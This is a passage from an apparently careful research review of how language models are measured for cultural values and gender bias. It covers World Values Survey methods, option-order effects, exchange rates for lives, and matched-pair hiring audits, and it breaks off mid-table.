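Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreements that two or three raters would not reveal.

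### Whether the knowledge is missing or unused

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have learned about different values but express one set by default. *The Culture Funnel* claims that developers cannot align a model with what its data lacks. These conclusions can both be true because the two studies concern different kinds of knowledge. English web text contains a lot of religious writing, so a model asked for varied responses to a grieving person can easily include a prayer, even if it has learned little about how a family in Gujarat mourns.

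In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) suspect the problem begins in pretraining. They compared four small Llama and Qwen models' judgements of abusive posts with those of people from different regions. When they based the models' profiles on three of the four datasets, the models were least like men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. About 22 per cent of these men were among the quarter of raters closest to the models, compared with about 29 per cent of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The African men were the largest group of raters (169 people), so Lai and colleagues argue that recruiting more varied raters would probably not be enough.

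The evidence does not support that conclusion. The researchers did not train the models on these people's ratings, so the size of the group could not have made a difference. The pattern also became less consistent when the researchers based the models' profiles on the same dataset that the raters had worked on. One of the Llama models was then closer to the young African men than to eight of the other nine groups. Lai and colleagues present the pretraining explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it by changing the pretraining data.

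A decisive test would compare two models trained in the same way, except that one never saw text by or about a particular culture. Researchers would ask both for advice, first with an ordinary prompt, then by naming the culture, and finally by requesting several different answers. People from that culture would judge the results. If both models did well only with the second or third prompt, the removed text was not essential and the problem was how the models answer by default. If only the model trained on the text did well, the knowledge had to come from the data. If that model also needed the second or third prompt to do well, developers would need both to include the text and to change how the model answers by default.

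Training two large models from scratch would be expensive. A cheaper experiment would take one existing model and compare the effects of adding text from the culture, offering raters more varied answers, and doing both. The results may vary by topic, since the labels that Sahu and colleagues added to Tiny Aya's training data helped it with etiquette but not with facts about everyday life.

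## Whether measurements of a model's cultural values can be trusted

Much of the evidence that chatbots lean towards Western values comes from giving them surveys written for people. Sceptics suspect that some of this lean would disappear if the questions were worded or laid out differently. Several teams have tested this.

### How the standard method works

Researchers usually take their questions from the World Values Survey. They ask a model each question separately and tell it to pick one of the listed answers. They convert the answers to numbers, measure how far each is from the answers people gave in a particular country, and average these distances over all the questions. They then describe the model as closest to the country with the smallest average distance. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) applies a version of this method to GPT-5.4 and Claude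 Sonnet 4.6.

One question asks how important God is in your life, from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). The average answer is 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China, according to Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. Suppose a model answers 7. A common measure, the mean squared difference, rescales the answers so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, then squares the gap between the model and each country:

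United States: (0.667 − 0.633)² ≈ 0.001

Slovakia: (0.667 − 0.600)² ≈ 0.004

China: (0.667 − 0.200)² ≈ 0.218

On this question, the model is closest to the United States and very far from China.

Comparing averages can hide a poor match, however. Suppose half the people in a country answer 1, the other half answer 10, and a model always answers 5. The averages are 5.5 and 5, so the model looks almost perfect, though nobody in the country gave its answer. Czolgowski and Iyasele therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other:

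W = (1/9) × Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, summed over k = 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for the model. In this example, F is always 0.5, while G is 0 up to k = 4 and 1 from k = 5. Each of the nine terms is 0.5, so the distance is 0.5, which is half the maximum.

### The early results and their successors

Three early studies used different versions of the method, and all found that models' answers were closest to those of WEIRD societies. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues (2023) collected repeated answers from a model and measured their distance from human answers with a statistic from population genetics. In *Cultural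 bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) took the most probable answer from each of five GPT models. In that study, telling the later GPT models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's values for 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

Later work has mostly found the same lean. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared the cultural values of eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with those of six countries. Taken together, the models were closest to the United States. Naming a country in the prompt improved the overall match for seven of the eight, but left them slightly further from Iran.

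A model's answers can also match a country's values by coincidence. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, told ten older models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. They used Geert Hofstede's questionnaire, which scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism. The models' answers stayed near the global average whichever country the researchers named. India appeared to be the best match only because it is close to that average.

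To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from the country. A model that gave the global average every time would score 1. The United States scored 1.99, and only four other countries scored above 1, none higher than 1.13. For the remaining 15 countries, the models would have come closer by ignoring the role and giving the global average.

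Czolgowski and Iyasele tested whether models favour the country where their developers are based. They had three models answer the question about God 100 times as each of 63 kinds of person, defined by country, sex, age and education. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which the latest wave of the survey did not cover. The table gives the average Wasserstein distances, where lower means closer.

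| Distance from people in | Bielik-11B (Polish model) | Gemma3-12B (American model) | Qwen3-4B (Chinese model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |

No model was closest to its home country, and the Chinese model was furthest from China. Sukiennik and colleagues had also found that Chinese models matched the United States better than American models did. But the newer result, from Czolgowski and Iyasele, rests on a single question, and its figures for Gemma are hard to reconcile. They write that Gemma answered 7 for nearly everyone, but always answering 7 where the average is 2.8 would give a distance of at least 0.47, not 0.199.

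### What the audit of personal advice measured

More people ask a chatbot for advice than ask it how important God is in its life. The April 2026 audit *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, by an independent researcher, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas. In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. The prompts covered ten countries and nine languages, including English, although the abstract gives the number of languages as seven.

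Two AI judges scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The researcher then subtracted a benchmark for the country, based on the average answer there to a related question in the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmarks. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was widest for dilemmas about marriage and women's careers. Advice on whether to challenge a manager was slightly more deferential than the benchmarks.

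The following averages, calculated from the audit's figures, show where the gaps for three countries come from.

| Country | Advice score | Survey benchmark | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The advice for Nigeria and Japan differed by only 0.23 points. About nine-tenths of the difference between the two countries' gaps between advice and benchmark comes from the benchmarks. Japan's benchmark was 5.00, the top of the scale, for four of the ten dilemmas, so the advice on those could not have been more individualist than the benchmark. Nigeria's was about 1 for four dilemmas, so the advice on those could hardly have been less individualist. The researcher concludes that the models hold an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society, but the ceiling on Japan's scores could explain part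 of the result.

If the scale works as the audit describes, Japan's national average of 5.00 would mean that every respondent in Japan gave the most extreme answer. More probably, 5.00 marks the most individualist country in some comparison, which would mean the benchmarks and the judges' scores are on different scales. The audit also appears to mislabel two survey questions. It uses question 45 for attitudes to divorce and question 71 for deference to authority, but in the survey's Wave 7 questionnaire, question 45 is about respect for authority and question 71 is about confidence in the government.

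The figure of +0.76 therefore does not reliably measure how far the advice departs from local values. The advice scores do not depend on the benchmarks, and they averaged between 3.6 and 4.3, on the individualist side of the scale, for every country except India. But the judges knew which country each person came from, agreed with each other only moderately, and may share the models' leanings. Nobody from the countries concerned rated the advice.

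Language had a small and inconsistent effect. When the prompt named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist.

### When the layout of a question changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether survey results stay the same when only the presentation changes. They put 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' dataset to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked the models to reply with either an option's number or its text.

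Changing the order or format often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. With four options, one step is 0.33, so the average moves by about 0.114 if a third of the answers shift one step in the same direction. Reversing the order could therefore make a model's answers seem to match a different country's.

Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters in pairs that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and had the models judge which applicant they preferred. They varied the rating scale, the role they gave the model, whether it had to give reasons, and whether it compared the letters or rated them separately. Of the 24 combinations of change and cultural dimension, 13 showed a significant effect at the 1 per cent level. Asking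 for reasons produced the largest shifts.

People's answers also depend on how a survey presents its questions, and Khan and colleagues chose several of their changes in presentation because these are known to affect people. They did not run the same tests on human participants, so their results cannot show that people answer more consistently than models. One of the changes, asking for reasons, also alters more than the layout of the questions.

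A comparison with people suggests that models answer questionnaires differently. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. People who agreed more with the statements tended to agree less with their opposites, with correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 between the two scores. Models that agreed more with the statements also tended to agree more with their opposites, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.81. Researchers who use a questionnaire without reversed statements could mistake this general tendency to agree for a set of values.

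### Whether a few answers reveal a culture

Survey studies often draw broad conclusions from a few topics. To test whether this is reliable, Khan and colleagues had models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores. Groups based on one or two of the six dimensions matched those based on all six little better than chance. The same was true of real national data, so the problem is narrow testing rather than AI. A model that matches Americans on religion may not match them on work or family.

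Czolgowski and Iyasele found that some information carries over between topics. They trained Bielik on how the five groups of Americans it matched worst had answered non-religious questions. Its distance from those groups on the question about God fell by 16.8 per cent. But after this training, older Chinese people became the group it matched worst.

Khan and colleagues also told models to answer as people from 15 countries. The gap between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the gap between people in different countries, or 1.94 times when software had optimised the prompts. Part of this may be because national averages cluster together, whereas a model has to choose one option. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated Tao and colleagues' method on five models with downloadable weights, and found that optimised prompts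 usually brought answers closer to the target country's than hand-written ones did. Naming a country in the prompt often brings a model's answers closer to those of people there, but they may still be far off.

### Do models value lives unequally?

One widely discussed finding is that AI models value people's lives differently depending on their country. Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another. They reported that GPT-4o valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. The test had no option for valuing them equally.

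Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o's answers again favored some countries over others. When the scale included a middle option, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

This is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-4o ranks lives by nationality whenever someone asks. The forced choices still mean something, because a system that helps to distribute scarce medicine might not be able to stay indifferent. Training could also encourage the model to reply "no preference", whatever it would do in practice. Khan and colleagues tested only one model and averaged its ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had calculated how many lives in one country a model would exchange for one in another.

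Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, calculated these exchange rates for five models. They had the models make each choice either on its own or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 with the task, so a model that treated one life in one region as equal to two in another might treat it as equal to five when writing something else. The models' broad ranking of different kinds of outcome was more stable.

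The task also affected which countries the models favoured on subjective questions, such as which has "better vibes". All five models were relatively favourable to the Global North when the question stood alone and to the Global South when they were writing a video script. On these questions, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models leaned towards the Global South overall. Trhlik and colleagues were re-examining an audit by Kerche and colleagues, who had asked GPT-4o-mini to make 20.3 million comparisons between places and found that it consistently favoured the Global North. Both results may be right for the tasks the researchers chose, but neither shows which countries a model favours in general.

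### Whether better tests solve the problem

Asking a model each question many times can change how closely its values appear to match a country's. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 survey questions to four small models. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning and gave its single most probable answer, the mean squared difference between its answers and those from the United States was 0.188. When Libovický sampled its answers repeatedly, the difference fell to 0.022. For comparison, the difference was 0.009 between the United States and Britain, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The first method therefore put the model much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians, while repeated sampling put it about as close as one Western country is to another.

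Repeated sampling is closer to how people use chatbots, which normally choose their words with some randomness. But Libovický found that a model could match people's average answers well even when the correlations between its answers to different questions were unrealistic. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for instance, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral model matched American averages well, but the correlations between its answers differed from those among Americans far more than the correlations for any two countries in the study differed from each other. Repeated sampling also doesn't correct for a preference for the first or last option, so researchers have to change the order of the options as well.

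Comparisons between models may be more reliable than comparisons between models and countries. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two defensible actions, one of which was more secular or more supportive of personal freedom. The models' ranking stayed much more similar than chance would predict when the researchers changed the topic, the language, the model's role or the randomness of its answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also reports that alignment scores remained highly correlated when the prompts changed.

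The scores were less stable. Models chose the secular or freer option 57 per cent of the time when acting for a user, but 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. Some models in the middle of the ranking moved by 9 to 14 places. Didenko and colleagues also kept the options in a fixed order, and the secular or freer one came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where software could identify it. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore have looked more liberal than it was. No people answered the scenarios, so the scores cannot show which country a model resembles.

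Another response is to test models' choices instead of asking them about their values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions whose options reflected different values, and gave them to five American and five Chinese models. Rewording the prompt changed the models' choices much less than it changed their answers to a values questionnaire. The correlation between the values in their questionnaire answers and those in their choices was only 0.32. The 47 Americans who took both tests were not very consistent either, with a correlation of 0.41.

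The ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, whereas correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the variation between people is noise, because each person answered only about 107 questions, while most models answered all of them. Still, the agreement between American and Chinese models is further evidence that a developer's country does not reliably predict a model's values. All the participants were American, so the study cannot show whether the models would have matched people elsewhere.

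Open-ended questions avoid the problem of option order, but somebody still has to score the replies. *WorldView-Bench* (Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues, 2026) asked 175 open questions and measured how evenly the answers drew on different cultural perspectives. GPT-4o scored 13 per cent, while a group of AI agents, each told to represent a different culture, scored 94 per cent. Those instructions nearly guaranteed a high score, and an answer that draws on many cultures can still describe all of them badly.

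A test's format can greatly affect the results even when the questions have correct answers. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), GPT-4o mini chose the right option for 87.0 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. Human judges rated only 2.3 per cent of its written explanations fully correct. The test concerned knowledge rather than values, but it shows that a model's correct choices can reveal little about what it would write.

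### Culture as more than a national average

Some researchers reject the idea of culture behind these tests, so better sampling and scoring would not satisfy them. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, argue that the tests treat culture as a collection of facts and survey answers attached to fixed categories such as nationality. They draw on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who pointed out that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid but mean very different things. To understand a wink, an observer has to know the people involved and the situation.

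On this view, cultural alignment depends on whether a particular reply makes sense in the culture of the person receiving it, so a model itself has no level of cultural alignment. Suppose a woman asks whether to accept a husband her family has chosen. Researchers could learn little from her country's average attitude to divorce about what she would lose by refusing, or whether the reply correctly reflects her relationship with her parents. Orlowski and colleagues recommend asking users from different cultures about the replies they receive and studying how they use chatbots in daily life.

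Averages can misrepresent models as well as people. In an earlier study, Didenko and colleagues found that two Russian systems, YandexGPT and GigaChat, chose individualist options in some scenarios and collectivist ones in others. Averaging their answers would have made both systems look moderate.

Researchers also dispute the human benchmarks. Didenko and colleagues used a scale based on an index of "emancipative values" from the World Values Survey. The political scientist Sokolov found that most of this index does not measure the same thing in different countries. Welzel, who created the index, replies that such critics demand too strict a standard. If a question means different things in Sweden and Nigeria, the distance between a model's answer and each country's average is hard to interpret, however often researchers ask the model the question.

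Orlowski and colleagues' alternative, close study of conversations in one community, can reveal why a reply is insulting or useless, but it would be slow to repeat for 20 models in 60 countries. Surveys are still useful for finding broad patterns to investigate more closely.

### Which findings survive

The best-supported finding is that widely used models, by default, favour personal choice and self-expression over obedience and tradition. It appears in models' survey answers, in their written advice, and in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of models' everyday answers with people's choices. The order of options can skew survey answers, and biased AI judges can skew ratings of advice, but neither flaw could explain the lean in both. The evidence on how secular the models are is weaker, since Khan and colleagues note that the GPT models Tao and colleagues tested varied considerably on this.

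Several studies support the claim that models' values are closest to those of the United States, but the result depends on which countries and questions the researchers include. Precise measurements of a model's distance from a country's values are much less trustworthy, as are estimates of how many lives in one group a model treats as equal to one life in another. A change of a few points between two versions of a model means little unless the researchers have varied the order of the options, the wording and the task. Even a precise distance would not settle whether the model should move closer to that country's average.

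## Which way gender bias runs in current models

When researchers submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name, most recent language models slightly favour the woman. But models also tend to describe women as younger and less experienced than men, and some recommend lower pay for them. One would expect such descriptions from systems trained on text that contains stereotypes. The preference for women's names is more surprising, because men make up most of the AI workforce.

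### Where the United Nations' figures come from

In June 2026, UN Women's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* cited a study of 133 AI systems in which 44 per cent showed gender bias. Another UN Women page, *Artificial Intelligence and gender equality*, attributes the figure to a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, where Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi tracked publicly reported cases of bias. Their list, which they described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2021, went back to 1988 and contained roughly 133 systems, all biased in some way. Of these, 59 showed gender bias. The 44 per cent is therefore the share of known bias cases that involved gender, not the share of all AI systems that show gender bias.

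UN Women stated that about 20 per cent of language models' responses were sexist when researchers asked them to complete sentences that began with a person's gender, but the figure describes only one model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 not trained on human feedback. It comes from UNESCO and IRCAI's *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024), a report on models that are now obsolete. One of Llama 2's completions was "The woman was regarded as the property of her husband." ChatGPT, which had been trained on human feedback, wrote positive or neutral text about every group in more than 80 per cent of cases.

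Training on feedback did not remove milder stereotypes. The same report examined stories written by Llama 2 Chat, the conversational version, with 1,000 each about boys, girls, women and men. Stories about women mentioned a husband more often than stories about men mentioned a wife. An embedding model from OpenAI still linked women's names with family and men's with careers but, unlike earlier models, showed no significant link between gender and science.

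### Women written as younger and less experienced

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines the stereotype that working women are younger than working men. The US census shows no systematic age difference between the two groups. But in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women consistently appeared younger than men, and the gap was widest for occupations with high status and pay.

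Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, they measured how strongly 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", were associated with men and with old age. The two associations had a correlation of 0.87. Early work on word embeddings had left open whether such associations are prejudiced or accurately reflect the labour market. This one does not reflect the US labour market, though the census figures allowed a comparison only of broad industries, not single occupations.

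The team then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most prompts included a name, and the researchers matched the men's and women's names for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggested. For the same occupation, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

ChatGPT also scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and ten extra years of age added about 0.4 points more to a man's score than to a woman's. Older men scored highest, but young women outscored young men. These scores do not show how the model would treat a man and a woman with identical careers, because the résumés differed. ChatGPT may have scored older men highly partly because it had written better careers for them.

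Newer models also write stereotyped characters. In *StereoTales*, the AI testing company Giskard analysed more than 650,000 stories by 23 leading models in ten languages and found over 1,500 statistically significant stereotypes. The stereotypes cover many traits besides gender, and the harmful ones usually appeared in a single language or a group of culturally related languages.

### Identical applications under different names

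To isolate the effect of a name, researchers use matched-pair audits, which economists first ran on human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with typically White names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models, using real applications for teaching jobs, and found moderate race and gender gaps, with women modestly ahead of men.

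The broadest recent comparison is by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, who used about 6,000 real American job postings. For each one, they made up candidates with identical education, work history and age, and asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They tested 14 models for racial bias on 24,024 pairs each, and 13 of them for gender bias on 48,048 pairs each. If both candidates in a pair get the same answer, the pair adds nothing to the gap. The gap, in percentage points, is:

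100 × (b − c) / N

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the man gets a "yes", c is the number in which only the woman does, and N is the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5, this is 100 × (1,750 − 827) / 48,048, or 1.92 points in favour of men. The table shows seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Released | Only the man gets a "yes" | Only the woman gets a "yes" | Gap (points; minus favours women) |
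|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 1,750 | 827 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 1,137 | 3,926 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 597 | 1,484 | −1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 1,991 | 3,008 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 1,873 | 1,886 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 1,200 | 1,502 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 1,738 | 1,684 | +0.11 |

Of the 12 models released after GPT-3.5, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points. Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap. Because it answered "yes" for only a quarter of candidates, the 5.8-point gap made a woman about 26 per cent more likely than an otherwise identical man to get an interview.

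A model can have a gap near zero and still respond to names. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,422 pairs, or 7 per cent of the total, compared with 2,577 for GPT-3.5. It favoured the woman in some pairs and the man in others, so the differences cancelled out. Some of them may have been due to particular names rather than gender, but losing an interview over a name would harm a candidate just as much.

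Racial averages can hide differences between men and women. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications. They give the main results in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), an article for the economics site VoxDev. All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men. GPT-3.5, scoring out of 100, gave Black women 0.38 points more than equally qualified White men, White women 0.22 more, and Black men 0.30 less.

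If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, these small differences would raise Black women's chances of an interview by 1.7 percentage points and White women's by 1.4, and lower Black men's by 1.4. Gao and colleagues found that later models either favoured Black candidates or showed no significant racial gap. But they report that gap for men and women together, so an advantage for Black women could hide a penalty for Black men.

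In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two candidates for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the man's and woman's names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of cases, and each model favoured women by a statistically significant margin. Stating each candidate's gender on the CV raised the figure to 58.9 per cent. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the woman, the preference disappeared.

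Kyra Wilson and a colleague found the opposite in a well-publicised study. They ran 550 real résumés through AI tools, which favoured female names only 11 per cent of the time and White-associated names 85 per cent of the time, according to HR Dive. The tools were embedding models, which turn documents into vectors and compare them, rather than chatbots that make a decision in words. The result is a reason not to assume that all AI screening now favours women.

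### Why different tests give different answers

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but for gender this rests on one older model, GPT-3.5, whose bias was not consistent across studies. It favoured men in their audit and women in An and colleagues' experiment. Those two results conflict, possibly because Gao and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no decision and An and colleagues for a score out of 100, or because the studies used different versions of the model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, reports that Wang and Wu's *JobFair* (2024) found GPT-3.5 biased against men in every industry it covered. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) had GPT-3.5 both score and write résumés, and found that it associated women's names with less experience.

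Rozado's results show how much the form of the question can matter. When the models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's average score was only negligibly higher, and no single model showed a significant gap. A direct choice forces a decision between candidates whom the model would otherwise rate equally. Suppose a model uses names only to break ties, always in the woman's favour, and otherwise chooses men and women equally often. If t is the share of pairs that tie, then:

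(1 − t)/2 + t = 0.569, so t ≈ 0.14

Breaking ties in 14 per cent of pairs would be enough to produce Rozado's result, even if the separate ratings were perfectly equal.

The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender. The models chose the first candidate in 63.5 per cent of cases. By the same calculation, order would have to decide 27 per cent of pairs. Rozado could separate the two effects because each pair appeared twice, but an employer who pastes in two CVs once would not know whether order or gender had decided the outcome.

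Realistic details can reveal bias that simpler tests miss. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company names, descriptions of workplace culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10 per cent of candidates to hiring tests. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet then showed gaps in interview rates of up to 12 per cent, always in favour of women and Black candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in artificial tests, failed here. Changing how the models process race and gender internally worked better, usually reducing the gap to less than 1 per cent.

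### Why a model can favour women and still write them as junior

GPT-4o mini portrayed women as less experienced in Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment but favoured them in Gao and colleagues' audit. The results are compatible because the tasks are different. An audit supplies the candidate's education and work history. When the model writes a résumé from a name and an occupation, it has to make up those details, and it draws on whatever it associates with women in that job.

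Using one model to draft CVs and another to score them could still hurt women. If a chatbot understates a woman's experience when drafting her CV, a second model may score the CV lower even if that model slightly prefers women's names. A matched-pair audit of the second model would not detect this, because the understatement occurs when the chatbot drafts the CV.

The direction of bias also depends on whether a model is asked about hiring or pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models identical résumés under different names. The models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man. This is possibly because models reproduce what women usually earn when asked about salary, but apply what they have learned about fairness when asked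 whom to hire.

### Which jobs models recommend women for

A model can also choose women more often overall but disproportionately for lower-paid jobs. Suppose a model chooses between one man and one woman for each of 100 jobs. Half the jobs pay $60,000 and half pay $30,000. It chooses the woman for 25 of the 50 better-paid jobs and 40 of the 50 lower-paid ones. Women then get 65 of the 100 jobs, but their average salary is about $41,500, compared with $51,400 for the men.

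Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, found this kind of sorting in medium-sized models with downloadable weights. They showed six models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked whether an equally qualified "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" should get an interview. The models chose women more often for personal care and men more often for construction. Llama 3.1, which the researchers studied most closely, was more likely to choose women when an advertisement mentioned empathy or typing, and men when it mentioned advanced coding, night shifts or frequent travel.

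To compare pay fairly, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women for half of the jobs. Most models still chose women for lower-paid jobs. The pay gap in these models ranged from about 9 per cent for Llama 3.1 to 57 per cent for Ministral, though the older Llama 3 chose women for jobs that paid about 16 per cent more. Only 36 per cent of the advertisements gave a salary, so the gaps might differ across all the jobs.

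According to the study's abstract, most of the models also tend to favour men. However, this result depends on which candidate the prompt names first. Ministral chose women for 1.4 per cent of jobs when "Mr." and "Ms." appeared in one order and for 99.9 per cent when the order was reversed. Averaged over both orders, Gemma, Llama 3 and Granite favoured women, Qwen and Llama 3.1 favoured men, and Ministral was almost exactly even. The evidence that models match women and men to stereotypical jobs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they favour men overall.

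Rozado's results fit this pattern too. Women came out ahead in all 70 professions, though not by a significant margin for carpenters. But their lead tended to be larger in professions where women hold a larger share of American jobs (correlation 0.48).

Some of the discrimination in the Indian study began with employers. About 2 per cent of the advertisements stated a preference for a man or a woman, and the models usually followed it. Llama 3.1 recommended the preferred gender for 87 per cent of the advertisements seeking men and 90 per cent of those seeking women.

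### Choosing a pronoun in translation

Translation can force a model to guess a person's gender. Turkish uses the pronoun *o* for "he", "she" and "it", so *O bir doktor* can mean "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor". Translation systems have tended to use "he" for doctors and pilots, and "she" for nurses and flight attendants. The same problem arises when gender-neutral English is translated into a language that marks gender. Smith and Rustagi give the example of software that translated "the doctor" and "the nurse" into Spanish as *el doctor* (male) and *la enfermera* (female).

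If 60 per cent of the doctors in a translation system's training text are men and the system always picks the most likely pronoun, it will write "he" every time. Adding text about female doctors would change nothing until women became the majority, and then the system would always write "she". Developers can fix this by designing the system to show both translations or ask the user which one is right.

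Smith and Rustagi's example is from 2021 and does not show how often current chatbots make this mistake. A chatbot that reads a whole passage can use clues such as a woman's name two sentences earlier. Without such clues, it still has to guess, ask or offer both versions.

### Whether post-training explains the preference for women

A popular explanation is that developers tried to remove bias against women in post-training and went too far. Gao and colleagues suggest that successive versions first reproduced the prejudice in their pretraining data, were then overcorrected, and have since moved towards neutrality. Their audit cannot test this, because the finished models it compares also differ in size, data and design. An and colleagues also suggest overcorrection as a possible cause, along with internet training text that may overrepresent certain social views.

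*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched six models for biases that they do not mention when explaining their decisions. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women. The paper treats overcorrection as a hypothesis and suggests testing this by comparing a pretrained model with its post-trained version, or by checking whether models favour women in typically male jobs as well as typically female ones.

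Rozado's study provides some of the evidence for the latter test. If models only copied occupational stereotypes, they should favour men as carpenters and engineers, but they did not favour men in any of the 70 professions. Something in addition to stereotypes seems to raise women's chances across professions. This does not show that post-training is the cause, and Rozado leaves the question open.

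More direct evidence comes from *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), which followed models through post-training. The models wrote about people in various occupations, from prompts that didn't specify gender. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on worked examples, 2.77 times after training on preference data, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The pretrained model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

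A calculation with invented starting figures shows how both can happen. If a pretrained model makes 30 per cent of managers women, the odds of a manager being a woman are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 3.14 gives 1.35, which means 57 per cent of managers are women. The table applies the same multiplier to two other jobs.

| Occupation | Women before post-training (%) | Women after post-training (%) |
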